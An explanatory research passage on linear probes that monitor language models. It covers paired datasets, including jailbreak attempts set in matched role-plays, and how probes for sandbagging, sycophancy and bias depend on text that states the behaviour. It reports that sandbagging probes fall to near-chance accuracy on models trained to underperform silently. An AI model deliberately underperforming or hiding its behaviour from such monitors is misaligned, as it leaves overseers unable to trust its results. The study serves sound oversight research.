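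The same model writes both twins on the same subject, so recognising the original collection no longer helps a classifier. A classifier could still learn the label from particular words if they kept appearing under the same label, so Wu and Wei tracked such words and had later pairs use them under the opposite one. For attempts to bypass safety training, they put both twins inside the same surrounding text. A classifier then can't succeed by detecting a role-play, because half of the role-plays contain a harmless request.

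Probes can still learn from data of this kind, but they need more examples or a larger model. With a million labels on pairs of true and false statements, the probe error (1 − AUROC) was 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.056 on one with 72 billion. A probe needed about 8,200 labels on the small model and 240 on the large one to get halfway from chance to its lowest error. On many public datasets, probes were nearly perfect with only 32 labels, which is less impressive if the wording alone reveals the label.

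### Text that states the behaviour

Developers also use probes to monitor a language model's behaviour, such as sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it can, for example on a test of dangerous abilities. To get examples, a researcher can instruct a model to sandbag. The instruction, or the model's written reasoning about it, then contains an explicit description of the behaviour, and a probe can learn to detect that text.

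*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes that detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The researchers also trained models to behave in the target way without stating it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. The difference doesn't measure the effect of filtering, because the tests used different models and the extra training may have changed the activations that the probes use. Further training doesn't always make a probe less accurate. Tsatsos trained probes on base models, and they worked about as well on later versions of the same models. But those probes detected harmful requests, and a probe for sandbagging may be less robust.

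Text that states the behaviour can be a valid cue. An instruction to fail a test is good evidence of sandbagging, and a monitor should respond to it. But a person or a text classifier could find the same instruction without access to the activations. A probe would be most useful for a model that sandbags without stating it. On the models trained to do this, the AUROC of 0.51 is hardly better than guessing.
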